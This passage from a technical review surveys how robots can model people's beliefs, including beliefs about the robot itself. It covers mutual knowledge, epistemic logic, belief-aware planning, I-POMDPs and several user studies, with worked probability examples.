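Knowing what each person has seen is not the same as knowing what they share. Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, a chapter from 1981, show how hard it is to say what sharing requires. A woman asks a friend whether he has ever seen the film showing at the Roxy tonight. She means *Monkey Business*. That morning they both read in the newspaper that the film was *A Day at the Races*, but a later edition corrected this. Clark and Marshall vary who knows about the correction:

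- Only she has seen it. He will think of the wrong film.
- He has seen it too and circled it. She notices his circle, but he doesn't know that she has. Both know the right film, but he thinks she is still going by the early edition, so he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*.
- She marks the correction herself and later watches, unseen, as he finds her mark. Now she knows that he knows that she knows. But he thinks she expects him to go by the early edition, and he may still pick the wrong film.

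Adding another layer of "she knows that he knows" solves each case, but the problem returns with a slightly more elaborate story. To be certain of being understood, she would have to check an infinite list of conditions. Each check takes time, yet people produce phrases like "the film at the Roxy" in a few seconds. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had condensed the list into one self-referential statement: we both know the fact, and we both know this. Clark and Marshall reply that this statement would take just as much checking as the list.

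Their solution is that people look for a single piece of evidence that justifies assuming the whole list. One kind is physical co-presence. In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* explains that two people who are together and attending to roughly the same thing assume that they share what they both perceive. Another is earlier conversation, since people generally assume that whatever has already come up is shared. A third is membership of a community. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the examples of French Canadians and dentists, who have common ground with fellow members they have never met.

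A robot can look for all of this evidence by seeing who is in the room, keeping a transcript and reading staff badges. A badge is especially useful because it helps the robot guess what a person believed before meeting it. A robot that knows Ana works in a hospital full of delivery carts has some reason to expect her to doubt that it is careful.

People seem to infer shared knowledge from public events. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave participants stories in which two characters learned of an event such as a car crash. When the characters witnessed it in each other's presence, participants were 88 per cent confident that both characters knew about it. They were 76 per cent confident that the characters held beliefs about each other's beliefs at two layers, and 73 per cent confident at six. When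 asked whether beliefs nested to any depth would be justified, they said yes 63 per cent of the time.

They also said yes 23 per cent of the time when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, although nothing in the story justified that answer. A robot that applies the co-presence rule strictly may therefore underestimate how much knowledge people assume is shared.

### Possible worlds and unseen events

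Dynamic epistemic logic lets a robot track beliefs that people don't share. It describes a situation as a set of possible worlds, each a complete account of how things might be. For each person, arrows lead from each world to the worlds that person would consider possible if the first were real. The person believes whatever is true in every world their arrows reach. If their arrows lead to one world where the cup is on the shelf and another where it is in the sink, they are unsure where the cup is.

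Suppose Ana and Ben are in the kitchen and the cup is on the shelf. There is one world, and both people's arrows lead back to it. Ana goes out, and Ben moves the cup to the sink. Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, handle such an event in three steps:

1. Make two copies of the existing worlds.
2. Leave the first copy alone and apply the event to the second, which now contains the real world.
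3. In the second copy, keep the arrows of everyone who saw the event, and redirect everyone else's to the first copy.

This leaves a shelf world and a sink world, and the sink world is the real one. Ben's arrow from the sink world leads back to it, so he correctly believes the cup is in the sink. Ana's leads to the shelf world, so she believes the cup is still on the shelf. To find what Ben thinks Ana believes, the robot follows Ben's arrow and then Ana's. It ends at the shelf world, so Ben is right about Ana. To find what Ana thinks Ben believes, the robot follows Ana's arrow and then Ben's. It ends at the shelf world again, so Ana is wrong about Ben.

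If Ana had stayed to watch, both arrows would lead from the sink world back to itself, so the robot could follow them in any order, any number of times, without leaving that world. One small diagram would then represent the whole infinite list, much as co-presence does for Clark and Marshall.

### A robot that passes false-belief tests

Dissing and Bolander built this logic into Pepper, a humanoid robot, and added two external cameras. People stood behind a table, moved coloured cubes between lidded boxes, and could leave the room and come back. The robot recognized their faces, tracked their hands and updated its diagram after every move.

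Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot acted out the Sally and Anne story in 25 runs. The robot identified the false belief correctly in every run. In most runs, though, the participants had to repeat at least one action that the robot had missed, usually because they had moved a cube so fast that the image blurred. The robot reasoned correctly about the events it detected, but the result is weak evidence of how it would do in a kitchen where nobody repeats the actions it misses.

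Dissing and Bolander also invented a second-order test with three people. The first person leaves the room. The second moves the cube from box 1 to box 2 and leaves, and the third moves it back. The first person returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again. The first and second people both believe, correctly, that the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered questions about this correctly, although it had not been programmed for that story. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first robot to pass a higher-order false-belief test.

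The robot also uses its model of people's beliefs to decide when to speak. When someone says which cube they have come for, the robot tells them where it is only if they have a false belief about its location. If they reach for a box, the robot assumes they want a cube they believe is inside, and tells them if that cube has moved.

The robot tracks people's beliefs about where objects are and their second-order beliefs about one another, such as what Ana thinks Ben believes, but it does not track what anyone believes about the robot. Only the people are agents in its model, and Dissing and Bolander assume that the robot itself is never wrong. The logic would allow the robot to be added as another agent. Standard versions of the logic can't represent someone giving up a false belief after hearing the truth, a harder problem that Dissing and Bolander expect to require a richer kind of model.

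### Planning to speak or to wait

Pepper reacts to false beliefs that already exist, but a robot that can foresee them while planning may be able to prevent them. *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, by Favier, Shekhar and Alami, gives the example of a person and a robot cooking pasta. While the person fetches the pasta from another room, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. When the person returns, they will see that the stove is on but can't see that the water has been salted, so they may add more salt.

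The planner labels each fact as one that people can see at any time, like whether the stove is on, or one that they learn only by watching the action that causes it, like whether salt has been added. It uses these labels to predict what the person will believe at each point in the plan. It then checks whether the person would act differently next if they had true beliefs instead. If so, the planner searches for the smallest set of facts that would remove the difference, and schedules the robot to tell the person those facts. If the robot cleaned the counter unseen, it doesn't mention this, because knowing it wouldn't change what the person does.

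Alternatively, the robot can wait to add the salt until the person is back and watching, and then it doesn't have to say anything.

Favier and colleagues generated 1,536 problems in three domains: cooking pasta, packing boxes and maintaining a car. Their group's previous planner solved only 7 per cent of the problems in which the person started with a false belief, and the new one found a valid plan for every problem. Beliefs diverged at some point in more than 87 per cent of the problems, but only 73 per cent of the plans included a message, falling to 68 per cent when the robot could also delay actions. These figures come from simulated people who behaved as the planner predicted. The planner tracks only beliefs about the world and does not allow for uncertainty, so a person either knows a fact or is wrong about it.

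Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, added uncertainty by using possible worlds. Their planner also includes the person's model of the robot, which the person uses to guess what the robot has been doing. In their main example, all the cubes from one table must go in one box and all those from another table in a different box, but it doesn't matter which group goes in which box. The person walks to the second table for a white cube while the robot handles a red one.

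By the time the person has picked up the white cube, the robot might have left the red cube on the table, picked it up, or put it in either box. The planner keeps all four possibilities because the person would consider each of them. When the person returns and sees that the red cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, they know it must be in one of the boxes. If the boxes are transparent, the person can see which one. If they are opaque, the person doesn't know where to put the white cube, so the robot can answer a question or volunteer that the second box is empty. If another cube from the first table still has to be placed, the robot can instead wait and put that cube in the correct box while the person watches.

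Keeping track of these possibilities is expensive, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of actions the robot takes unseen. The planner took these times on the cube problems:

| Cubes | Most actions the robot can take unseen | Most possible worlds | Planning time, transparent boxes | Planning time, opaque boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
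| 3 | 4 | 14 | 2.8 hours | 3.5 hours |

The robot needed to communicate only when the boxes were opaque. In a cooking domain, planning time rose from 38 seconds to 9 minutes as the number of unseen actions rose from two to four. Planning happens before the task starts, but Shekhar and colleagues still recommend the planner only for short face-to-face interactions. They had tested an earlier framework with users and were still evaluating this one.

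Of the systems described so far in this section, this planner comes closest to the second-order model a robot needs to communicate about itself. It represents what the person thinks the robot has done and may do next. But Shekhar and colleagues assume that the person understands the robot's abilities and task correctly, and their model can't represent mistaken views of the robot's preferences. They also set the person's beliefs in each possible world equal to the beliefs the person attributes to the robot. This rules out cases like the mislaid cup, where the woman knows where the cup is but thinks the speaker doesn't.

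*Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation*, a 2026 version of this work, keeps the corrective actions and messages and adds a model of how a person and a robot can act at the same time. The robot's policy has to suit whatever the person decides to do, including nothing. The robot also tries to satisfy the person's preferences as it estimates them, which is different from estimating what the person believes about the robot's preferences.

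### When a message is worth the interruption

Favier and colleagues' planner deals with any false belief that changes what the person does, even if the change adds only a few seconds. The robot in *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation* (Buehler and Weisswange, 2020) estimates what the person believes, predicts what they will do as a result, and works out how each possible message would change that. It sends the message with the greatest benefit, but only if that benefit outweighs the disruption of interrupting.

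Suppose a person who wrongly thinks a door is open will waste six steps walking to it, and an interruption is as bad as 1.5 wasted steps. If the probability that the person has this false belief is *p*, by the robot's estimate, speaking saves 6*p* steps on average, so the robot should speak if *p* is above 0.25. If the person is about to see the door anyway and would waste only one step, the robot should keep quiet even if it is certain the person is wrong.

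In Buehler and Weisswange's example, a simulated person walks through a grid of corridors to one of two possible goals. Each move carries a penalty of 1 point and each message a penalty of 1.5. The person thinks a closed door is open. When they turn towards it for the second time, the robot infers the mistake and tells them about the door. A general warning would have helped less, because the person would not have known whether they were wrong about the door or about the goal.

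In another case, the person doesn't know that the door is closed but will see it after one step, so the robot says nothing. In a third, they have the wrong goal in mind and don't know whether the door is open. Telling them the right goal would send them to check the closed door first, which would leave them worse off, so the robot doesn't correct them yet.

These beliefs are about the world and the task. The simulated person takes each message at face value and never asks why the robot chose it. Buehler and Weisswange acknowledge that a real person might ask. For example, someone told that the door is closed could reason that the robot would mention the door only if the person's goal lay beyond it. To allow for this, the robot would have to model the person's view of the robot, which Buehler and Weisswange expect would take more computation and make misunderstandings more likely.

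The robot also uses the person's movements to correct its estimate. The researchers had already tried this part with people. Bühler (also spelled Buehler) and Weisswange (2019) report in *Online inference of human belief for cooperative robots* that their filter predicted participants' actions reasonably well and gave some insight into what they were aware of.

*Theory of mind and information relevance in human centric human robot cooperation* (Bühler, 2022) reports user studies of two collaborative tasks. When the robot adapted its messages to the participants, they recovered much earlier from being unaware of something important, and the method avoided unnecessary interruptions that other communication strategies would have caused. This is good evidence that the messages were useful, but weaker evidence that the robot had the participants' beliefs right, since a well-timed fact can help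 someone even when the robot has misidentified their mistake.

A larger study, *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested a robot that collected and delivered items while estimating where people thought the items were and in what order they wanted them. Among 110 participants, taking these beliefs and desires into account made the robot's behaviour more transparent and reduced misunderstandings. This robot, too, modelled people's desires and their beliefs about the world, but not their beliefs about what the robot preferred.

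### Where the record goes wrong

Open-loop tracking needs a rule for inferring what a person believes from what was in front of them. In Favier and colleagues' planner, anyone who walks into the kitchen immediately learns every visible fact about it. But people can look at a stove without noticing that it is on, or see something without recognizing it. *Dissecting Common Ground* examines Clark and Marshall's account in the operating room of a teaching hospital, where trainees have to learn to recognize the structures in an endoscope image. A trainee may look at the same image as a surgeon without recognizing what the surgeon sees in it.

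One way to find such errors is to ask people what they believe. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) had people play a cooking game with an autonomous agent and regularly questioned them about the situation, to compare their answers with the beliefs the models predicted.

People also forget, and messages get lost. In *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning*, Renoux, Veiga and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that patrols a corridor and reports the colour of an alarm to an operator. The robot estimates both the colour and what the operator believes the colour is, which is again a belief about the world. The model includes the probability that a message gets through and the probability that the operator's belief stays the same from one step to the next when the robot sends nothing. Renoux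 and colleagues include the second probability because operators may have other sources of information, but a designer could also use it to model forgetting.

If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.95, then just after reporting a red alarm the robot estimates a 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 probability that the operator believes it is red. Without another message, this falls to 0.71 after five steps and 0.62 after ten. In simulations, the robot sent only relevant messages and adapted to the channel's reliability. But the parameters describe operators in general, so the estimate after ten steps is 0.62 whether the operator wrote the colour down or forgot it at once.

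Unexpected starting beliefs matter less when they are about where something is, because someone who sees a cube go into a box will believe it is there, whatever they thought before. This is a large part of why these systems work as well as they do, but it doesn't apply to preferences like the one Ana and Ben were judging.

Suppose the robot assumes that everyone initially gives caution a probability of 0.4, and it has recorded that Ana was in the room for three slow carries. By the same calculation as before, it concludes that her probability is now 0.95. But Ana started at 0.2, so seeing all three carries would have brought her only to 0.87. She was also reading a message on her phone during two of them, so she saw only one and is at 0.43. Most of the robot's error comes from counting the two carries she missed, and it would have made that mistake even if it had known her starting probability.

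The robot now holds out a hot cup, and Ana steps back. An open-loop robot can record that she moved, but it has no rule for inferring from her movement that it was wrong about what she believed.

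## Inferring the person's beliefs from what they do

Closed-loop inference gives the robot such a rule. The robot still predicts what Ana believes, but it treats what she does next as evidence about whether the prediction was right. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.9 probability that she watched all three slow carries, which would put her at 0.87, and a 0.1 probability that she watched only one, which would leave her at 0.43. Suppose also that people at 0.87 step back from a hot cup 5 per cent of the time, and people at 0.43 do so 60 per cent of the time. When Ana steps back, the probability that she watched only one carry rises from 0.1 to

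(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 0.57.

The robot now has a reason to show her another slow carry before it offers the cup again.

The robot has no record of Ana's years among delivery carts, but those years affect how close she lets it come, which it can observe. This is the main attraction of inferring people's beliefs from what they do. But the robot also needs a theory of how people act on what they believe about it. In the example, that theory consists of the figures of 5 and 60 per cent, and the conclusion depends on their accuracy.

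### Adding the person's model of the robot

Intention-aware planning already works this way for goals. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a vehicle approaching a pedestrian estimates a 0.51 probability that they will stay on the pavement and a 0.49 probability that they will cross. A planner that acts only on the more likely intention speeds up to pass. Then the pedestrian starts to turn, the probabilities change to 0.35 and 0.65, and the vehicle brakes too late. A POMDP planner accounts for both possibilities from the start and for what it will soon observe, so it can wait to speed up until the pedestrian's next few steps make the intention clearer.

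Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also tested their method at a road junction, where the hidden variable was how cautious the other driver was, instead of a destination. But the pedestrians in their model kept away from the vehicle as if it were a nearly stationary obstacle, and had no beliefs about what it was trying to do.

A method for carrying a table partly includes such a view. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues had 69 people each turn a table with a simulated robot so that the two could carry it out of a room. The robot did better facing the door, because its sensor could then detect the exit, but they designed the task so that people would prefer the opposite direction. When the person and the robot chose different directions, the table didn't move.

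The robot's hidden variable was the person's adaptability, the probability that they would switch to the robot's plan after a disagreement. It considered five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If it starts with a probability of 0.2 for each and the person insists on their own direction, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, leaving aside a small allowance for random choices. The average adaptability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The robot gives way if it concludes that the person won't adapt, and otherwise keeps pushing for the better plan.

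People were more likely to switch to the better plan with this robot than with one that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. They also trusted it more than a robot that always insisted. But adaptability does not explain why someone insists. One person may be stubborn, while another may think the robot can see the door equally well from either side. Telling the second person about the sensor would probably help, but the robot cannot tell the two people apart.

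In *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots*, Görür, Rosman and colleagues use people's reactions to the robot as evidence. If someone refuses an offer of help, the robot may have misread what they were doing, or it may have read that correctly but they want to do it alone, for example because they think the robot would damage the object. The proposed planner represents the wish to be left alone, but not the belief about the robot that led to it. The researchers had tried only part of the system, on synthetic data.

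The planner needs another hidden variable to represent that belief. In the example of the robot arm that people pass on their way to a door, an intention-aware planner tracks where the person is and which door they want. A designer can add a label for what the person expects of the arm, such as "thinks it stays put", with a fixed table of how people with that label walk. The problem is still an ordinary POMDP. It becomes an interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, when the designer replaces the label with a model of someone who has beliefs about the arm, updates them after seeing it move, and chooses a path accordingly.

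In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) define the I-POMDP, whose hidden state, called an interactive state, pairs a state of the physical world with a model of the other agent. The model can be a simple rule, such as "each action is equally likely", or it can include the agent's beliefs and preferences, with the agent assumed to act rationally on them. They also assume that no agent can observe another's model or change it directly. A robot can therefore change what Ana believes only by doing something she can perceive, like carrying a cup slowly.

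### Nesting and the belief update

If the person's model of the robot can contain the robot's model of the person, the nesting never ends. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it by building the models from the bottom up:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, and treats what others do as noise. Its problem is an ordinary POMDP.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about which level-0 model fits the other agent.
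- A level-2 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about which level-1 model fits the other agent.

In the cup example, the level-0 agents are a robot that prefers speed and a robot that prefers caution. Ana is at level 1 and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the cautious robot. A robot that is unsure whether she assigns 0.2 or 0.6 is at level 2, the lowest level at which an agent can have a second-order model.

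After each step, the robot updates its belief about the physical state *s* and the person's model *m*. The new probability of a state *s′* and a model *m′* is proportional to the sum, over everything that may have been true before and everything the person may have done and seen, of

P(*s*, *m*) × P(person's action | *m*) × P(*s′* | *s*, both actions) × P(robot's observation | *s′*, both actions) × P(*m′* | *m*, what the person saw).

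An ordinary POMDP update has only the first, third and fourth factors and no separate model of the person. The second factor predicts what someone with model *m* would do, which is why Ana's step back counts as evidence. The last factor predicts how she will revise her beliefs after what she has seen. Open-loop tracking uses only this last factor, so an I-POMDP includes the same record of what a person has witnessed and adds a way to correct it.

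Modelling the other agent as noise has a drawback even when the noise matches that agent's average behaviour. In a game used by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, an agent must open one of two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. It can listen for growls first, but hears them from the correct side only 85 per cent of the time. A second agent may open a door in the meantime, after which the tiger's position is random again. An agent that treats the second agent's actions as noise can account for old growls being less reliable, but it never learns what the second agent tends to do, however long it plays.

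### Why exact solutions are out of reach

An agent can only approximate the update unless the nesting is limited, and even then the work multiplies with each level. If an agent considers at most *M* models at each level, solving an I-POMDP of level *l* requires solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that means about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead in even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to work in every case. For an unlimited number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

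*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) divides the difficulty into three "curses". The curse of dimensionality comes from the size of the hidden state. Ana's probability could be any number from 0 to 1, and the robot needs a distribution over all of them. The curse of history comes from the number of possible policies, which grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The curse of nested reasoning makes the other two worse, because they recur inside each model.

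Bai and colleagues' golf cart illustrates the curse of history, even without nesting. The cart can speed up, hold its speed or slow down. If each of these three actions could be followed by ten different observations, looking five steps ahead would mean considering (3 × 10)^5 sequences, or about 24 million. Their planner instead samples a limited number of possible futures. With 500 samples, it considers at most 3^5 × 500 sequences, or about 120,000, and the real cart could replan about three times a second.

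Sampling also helps with nested models, but less. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represent the agent's belief as a set of samples. Each sample contains a model of the other agent, with its own set of samples, and so on down to level 0. This makes nested beliefs easier to track, but it doesn't reduce the number of policies.

Tracking beliefs may be easier than choosing actions. *Parameterized complexity of theory of mind reasoning in dynamic epistemic logic* examines how hard it is to update beliefs about beliefs in the possible-worlds logic that Dissing and Bolander used for their robot, and concludes that the order of reasoning (how deeply the beliefs are nested) might not be a source of the intractability. A robot can therefore do much less computation if it uses a nested model to estimate what someone believes and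 a simpler method to choose its actions.

### How many levels are worth having

Extra levels of theory of mind would be worth adding if they greatly improved an agent's choices. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested this with simulated players in rock–paper–scissors, two five-option versions of it, and a bidding game. A zero-order player looked for patterns in its opponent's past moves. A first-order player also considered what it would do in the opponent's position, and a second-order player allowed for the possibility that its opponent was reasoning this way too.

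First-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents one order below them in most conditions. Third-order players had only a small advantage in rock–paper–scissors, and fourth-order players tended to win only if they adjusted to new evidence faster than their opponents. The third-order advantage was also small in the five-option version where each move still had a single best reply, which suggests that the value of deeper reasoning wasn't limited just by having only three moves to predict. De Weerd and colleagues found that the third-order advantage was close to zero in the bidding game.

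These are all games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so being hard to predict is an advantage. Ana, by contrast, has no reason to hide from the robot whether she wants tea. In *Negotiating with other minds*, the same researchers found a different pattern in negotiations, where the two sides' interests partly overlap (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017). First-order reasoning was of limited use to simulated negotiators, but second-order reasoning helped greatly because it let them consider how to communicate their interests. People who negotiated with these agents spontaneously used second-order reasoning when the agent could use it too.

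*Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, studies a fully cooperative game, the closest setting to a robot that communicates by moving. Two simulated players each have to move a token to a target square on a three-by-three grid, and only the sender knows the targets. The sender moves first, and the receiver has to work out her own target from the sender's route. The researchers counted the failed attempts before a pair could communicate every combination of targets. Senders preferred the shortest route to their own target in one version, and short routes that passed through the receiver's target, as people tend to do, in the other.

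| Sender | Receiver | Failures, shortest route | Failures, route through receiver's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Zero-order | 771 | 776 |
| Zero-order | First-order | 49 | 7 |
| First-order | First-order | 139 | 85 |
| Second-order | Zero-order | 258 | 249 |
| Second-order | First-order | 52 | 0 |
| Second-order | Second-order | 144 | 0 |

When routes passed through the receiver's square, a second-order sender never failed with a first-order receiver, because it could foresee which routes the receiver would find ambiguous. With a zero-order receiver, it failed 249 times on average, compared with 225 for a first-order sender. When senders took the shortest route, the best pair was a zero-order sender with a first-order receiver. The best depth of reasoning in cooperation therefore depends on the partner. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) also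 finds that agents built on language models coordinate better when they adapt to their partner's order of reasoning.

How deeply people reason about others' beliefs varies with the person and the task. According to *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025), people sometimes struggle with second-order reasoning when the payoffs are complicated, though step-by-step training helps. A robot that assumes Ana is reasoning about what it thinks of her may overestimate how deeply she is reasoning.

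The case for stopping at level 2 is therefore fairly good. A robot needs that level to represent Ana's beliefs about it, regardless of the scores in rock–paper–scissors. A third level would cover what she thinks the robot believes about her beliefs. That would matter if she stepped back to let the robot know she was wary, but probably not if she didn't mean to signal anything.

### What a wide path can reveal

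A small example shows how a robot can work backwards from an action to a belief about itself. A person walks past the robot arm by either a near path or a wide one. Suppose the paths have the following values, and people choose each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

| What the person believes | Value of near path | Value of wide path | Probability of wide path |
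|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stays put | 10 | 8 | e^8 / (e^10 + e^8) ≈ 0.12 |
| The arm may swing | 7 | 8 | e^8 / (e^7 + e^8) ≈ 0.73 |

The robot starts by giving each belief a probability of 0.50. If the person takes the wide path, the probability that they think the arm may swing becomes

(0.73 × 0.50) / (0.73 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.50) ≈ 0.86.

If they take the near path, it falls to 0.23. The robot has learned something about what this person thinks of it without asking them or knowing what they had seen it do before.

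The exponential rule allows for people who don't always choose the best option, but the result depends on how consistently they do. If all four values were half as large, people would choose less consistently, and choosing the wide path would raise the probability only to 0.70.

A more serious problem is that people have other reasons to take a wide path. Someone may be sure that the arm will stay put but like more space, so that the near path is worth 7 to them instead of 10. They will take the wide path with a probability of 0.73, the same as someone who expects a swing. Suppose the robot considers three kinds of people equally likely: those who expect a swing, those who like space, and those who do neither. After it sees one wide path, its probabilities for the three are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. Watching the same person pass a hundred more times won't separate the first two, because both explanations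 give each walk the same probability.

The difference affects what the robot should do next. If the person expects the arm to swing, the robot can reassure them that it will stay over the box. If they simply like space, they have no mistaken belief to correct, and the message only interrupts them.

To tell the explanations apart, the robot needs a situation where they predict different behaviour. Suppose the person later passes while the arm is visibly locked in place. Someone who likes space will still tend to keep away, but someone who was worried about a swing no longer has a reason to. If the person takes the near path, the probability that they had expected a swing rises from 0.46 to 0.68, and the probability that they like space falls to 0.21. A robot that sees each person only once in a corridor may never get that second observation.

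### A test in a grid world

Brooks and Szafir proposed this kind of inference for robots and ran the first test of it. They recruited 102 people online to move a character across a grid to one of three goals, past a virtual robot near the middle. Each person made five successful crossings with each of four kinds of robot: one that stayed still, one that moved at random, one that headed for the participant's starting square, and one that chased the participant.

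The researchers needed to know what each participant believed, so they explained how the robot would move, ran a practice round and asked participants to predict the robot's next move. Anyone who predicted wrongly went back to the explanation. The method then had to infer from each participant's moves alone which of the four robots they thought they were facing.

Brooks and Szafir used a much simpler I-POMDP than Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's. The robot and the person could both see the whole grid, and the person modeled the robot as following a fixed rule for how it moves, with no beliefs of its own. Brooks and Szafir also assumed that people did not change their minds during a crossing. For each of the four rules, the method calculated how good each move would be for someone who believed that rule, then applied the same exponential formula and Bayes' rule as in the path example.

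The researchers used data from 10 participants to set the values of reaching the goal and of each step, then tested the method on the other 92. It picked the correct model 45.2 per cent of the time (chance was 25 per cent) and had it among its top two choices 78.5 per cent of the time (chance was 50 per cent). People's moves therefore carried information about their beliefs, but a robot that acted on the method's first choice would have been wrong more often than right.

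In most of its mistakes, the method confused the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed goal, or the random robot with the chasing one. People can safely walk close to either of the first two robots, but not the last two. Brooks and Szafir suggest that a person's actions may reveal broad beliefs about a robot, such as whether it is safe to pass closely, better than they reveal the exact rule the person thinks it follows. For a robot arm beside a walkway, knowing those broad beliefs may be more useful.

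They had also hoped that accounting for people's different views of the robot would help infer where those people were going. They estimated each person's goal and model of the robot jointly, and compared the result with a method that assumed everyone treated the robot as a stationary obstacle. The simpler method did slightly better early in a crossing and the joint method slightly better later, but there was no clear difference overall. In this task, an ordinary intention-aware planner would have lost little by ignoring what people thought of the robot.

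The test favoured the method in one important way, because the researchers had taught each participant one of four known beliefs, whereas a real passer-by may have an idea of the robot that nobody anticipated. The test was also harder in another way, because the method did not use what the robot had done during the crossing. Brooks and Szafir recommend combining the two sources of evidence by predicting how the person's view will change with what they see, then correcting the prediction from what they do.

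Their model of what people want had no term for personal space, so it could not have recognized someone who habitually kept far away from every robot. Because each participant faced all four robots, a method that learned each person's usual distance might have done better.

### A learner that models its teacher

Callaghan and colleagues went further and used the inferred beliefs to decide what a machine should say. This report has already cited their card-sorting study as evidence that fitting a message to a person's beliefs helps. How the learner inferred those beliefs, and which part of the method helped, bears on whether closed-loop inference is worth the effort.

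Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. A rule sorts the cards by one of these features. For example, it might send red cards to the first bin and blue cards to the second, and allow green cards in either. There are 24 possible rules. The session ends only when the teacher correctly decides that the learner knows the rule.

In 2025, Callaghan and colleagues proposed tracing teachers' misunderstandings of the learner to how rationally each side interprets the other. For example, a teacher who doubted that the learner was rational might ignore its comments and work through the cards in a fixed order. The 2026 study models two more specific tendencies.

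The representativeness heuristic is judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. In the model, it makes teachers overestimate how much the learner gains from cards that look like the rule, so they keep placing red and blue cards and neglect cards that would rule out shape or number. Confirmation bias is looking for what fits one's expectations. It affects how teachers interpret the learner's comments, because they expect to hear about red and blue and not about diamonds. Both have the same mathematical form, a weight on similarity, applied to the teacher's cards in the first case and the learner's comments in the second.

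The learner keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly they rely on similarity. After each card, it raises the probability of the models that predicted that card. Each model also includes an estimate of what the teacher thinks the learner knows, so the learner gradually infers from the cards what the teacher believes about it.

The learner can then give two kinds of feedback. A confidence statement concerns the feature the learner would gain most from settling, and begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". An understanding statement names what the teacher seems to want the learner to know and adds what the learner still considers possible. To decide whether to make an understanding statement, the learner compares its own belief with the belief it thinks the teacher attributes to it. If it gives colour a probability of 0.5 but estimates that the teacher thinks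 it gives colour 0.95, the gap is 0.45. It makes the statement if this gap, weighted by how probable it considers the beliefs involved, exceeds a threshold that the researchers set by trial. A confidence statement always follows.

In simulations with an unbiased teacher, sessions were almost the same whether or not the learner modeled the teacher. With a biased teacher, sessions took longer, and by the end the second-order learner assigned a probability of 0.99 to the correct model of the teacher. The simulated teacher followed one of the models the learner was considering, so this was easier than understanding a person.

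For the study with people, the researchers recruited 35 volunteers and excluded five because three had misunderstood the task and two had software failures. Each person taught all three learners, in varying order, and earned a bonus for ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule. Every learner made a single confidence statement by default. The two comparison learners were zero-order and could not make understanding statements, so their two-part feedback consisted of two confidence statements. One of these learners gave two-part feedback when the second-order model would have detected a misunderstanding, and the other gave it at random.

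The study had no first-order learner. Such a learner would model the teacher's belief about the rule, but the teacher already knows the rule, so the estimate would add nothing.

This design lets the researchers separate the timing of the feedback from its content. They measured how much each card told the learner, as a share of what the best available card would have told it. To test timing, they looked at cards placed after a single confidence statement, which all three learners could make. Teachers chose more informative cards with the second-order learner, and with the zero-order learner that shared its timing, than with the random one. But a learner with that timing makes a single statement precisely when it has detected no misunderstanding. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing moments when the teaching was already going well with moments chosen at random.

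The evidence on content is stronger, because the second-order learner's two-part feedback led to more informative cards even than two-part feedback from the learner that shared its timing. For the comparison with the random learner, the researchers left out that learner's first two turns, because it could make two statements early on, when many informative cards were still available. The second-order learner's feedback differed here in its understanding statement, which it could make only because it had an estimate of what the teacher thought it knew.

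The effect on the sessions as a whole was small. Teachers tended to place fewer cards before successfully ending a session with the second-order learner, but the difference among the three learners was marginally significant. There was no significant difference in session time, teachers' confidence, the time spent choosing each card, or the number of cards placed after the learner knew the rule. Teachers also did not find the second-order learner easier to teach. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people tend to teach a second-order learner better without necessarily being aware of it.

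The learner was a virtual agent on a screen, so the study does not show whether a robot could make the same inferences from gestures, glances or the way someone walks. Placing a card is unusually clear evidence, because the software records exactly which card was placed and the teacher has no other reason to move it. The inferences were second-order because they concerned the teacher's beliefs about what the learner knew, but they did not cover beliefs about what the learner preferred.

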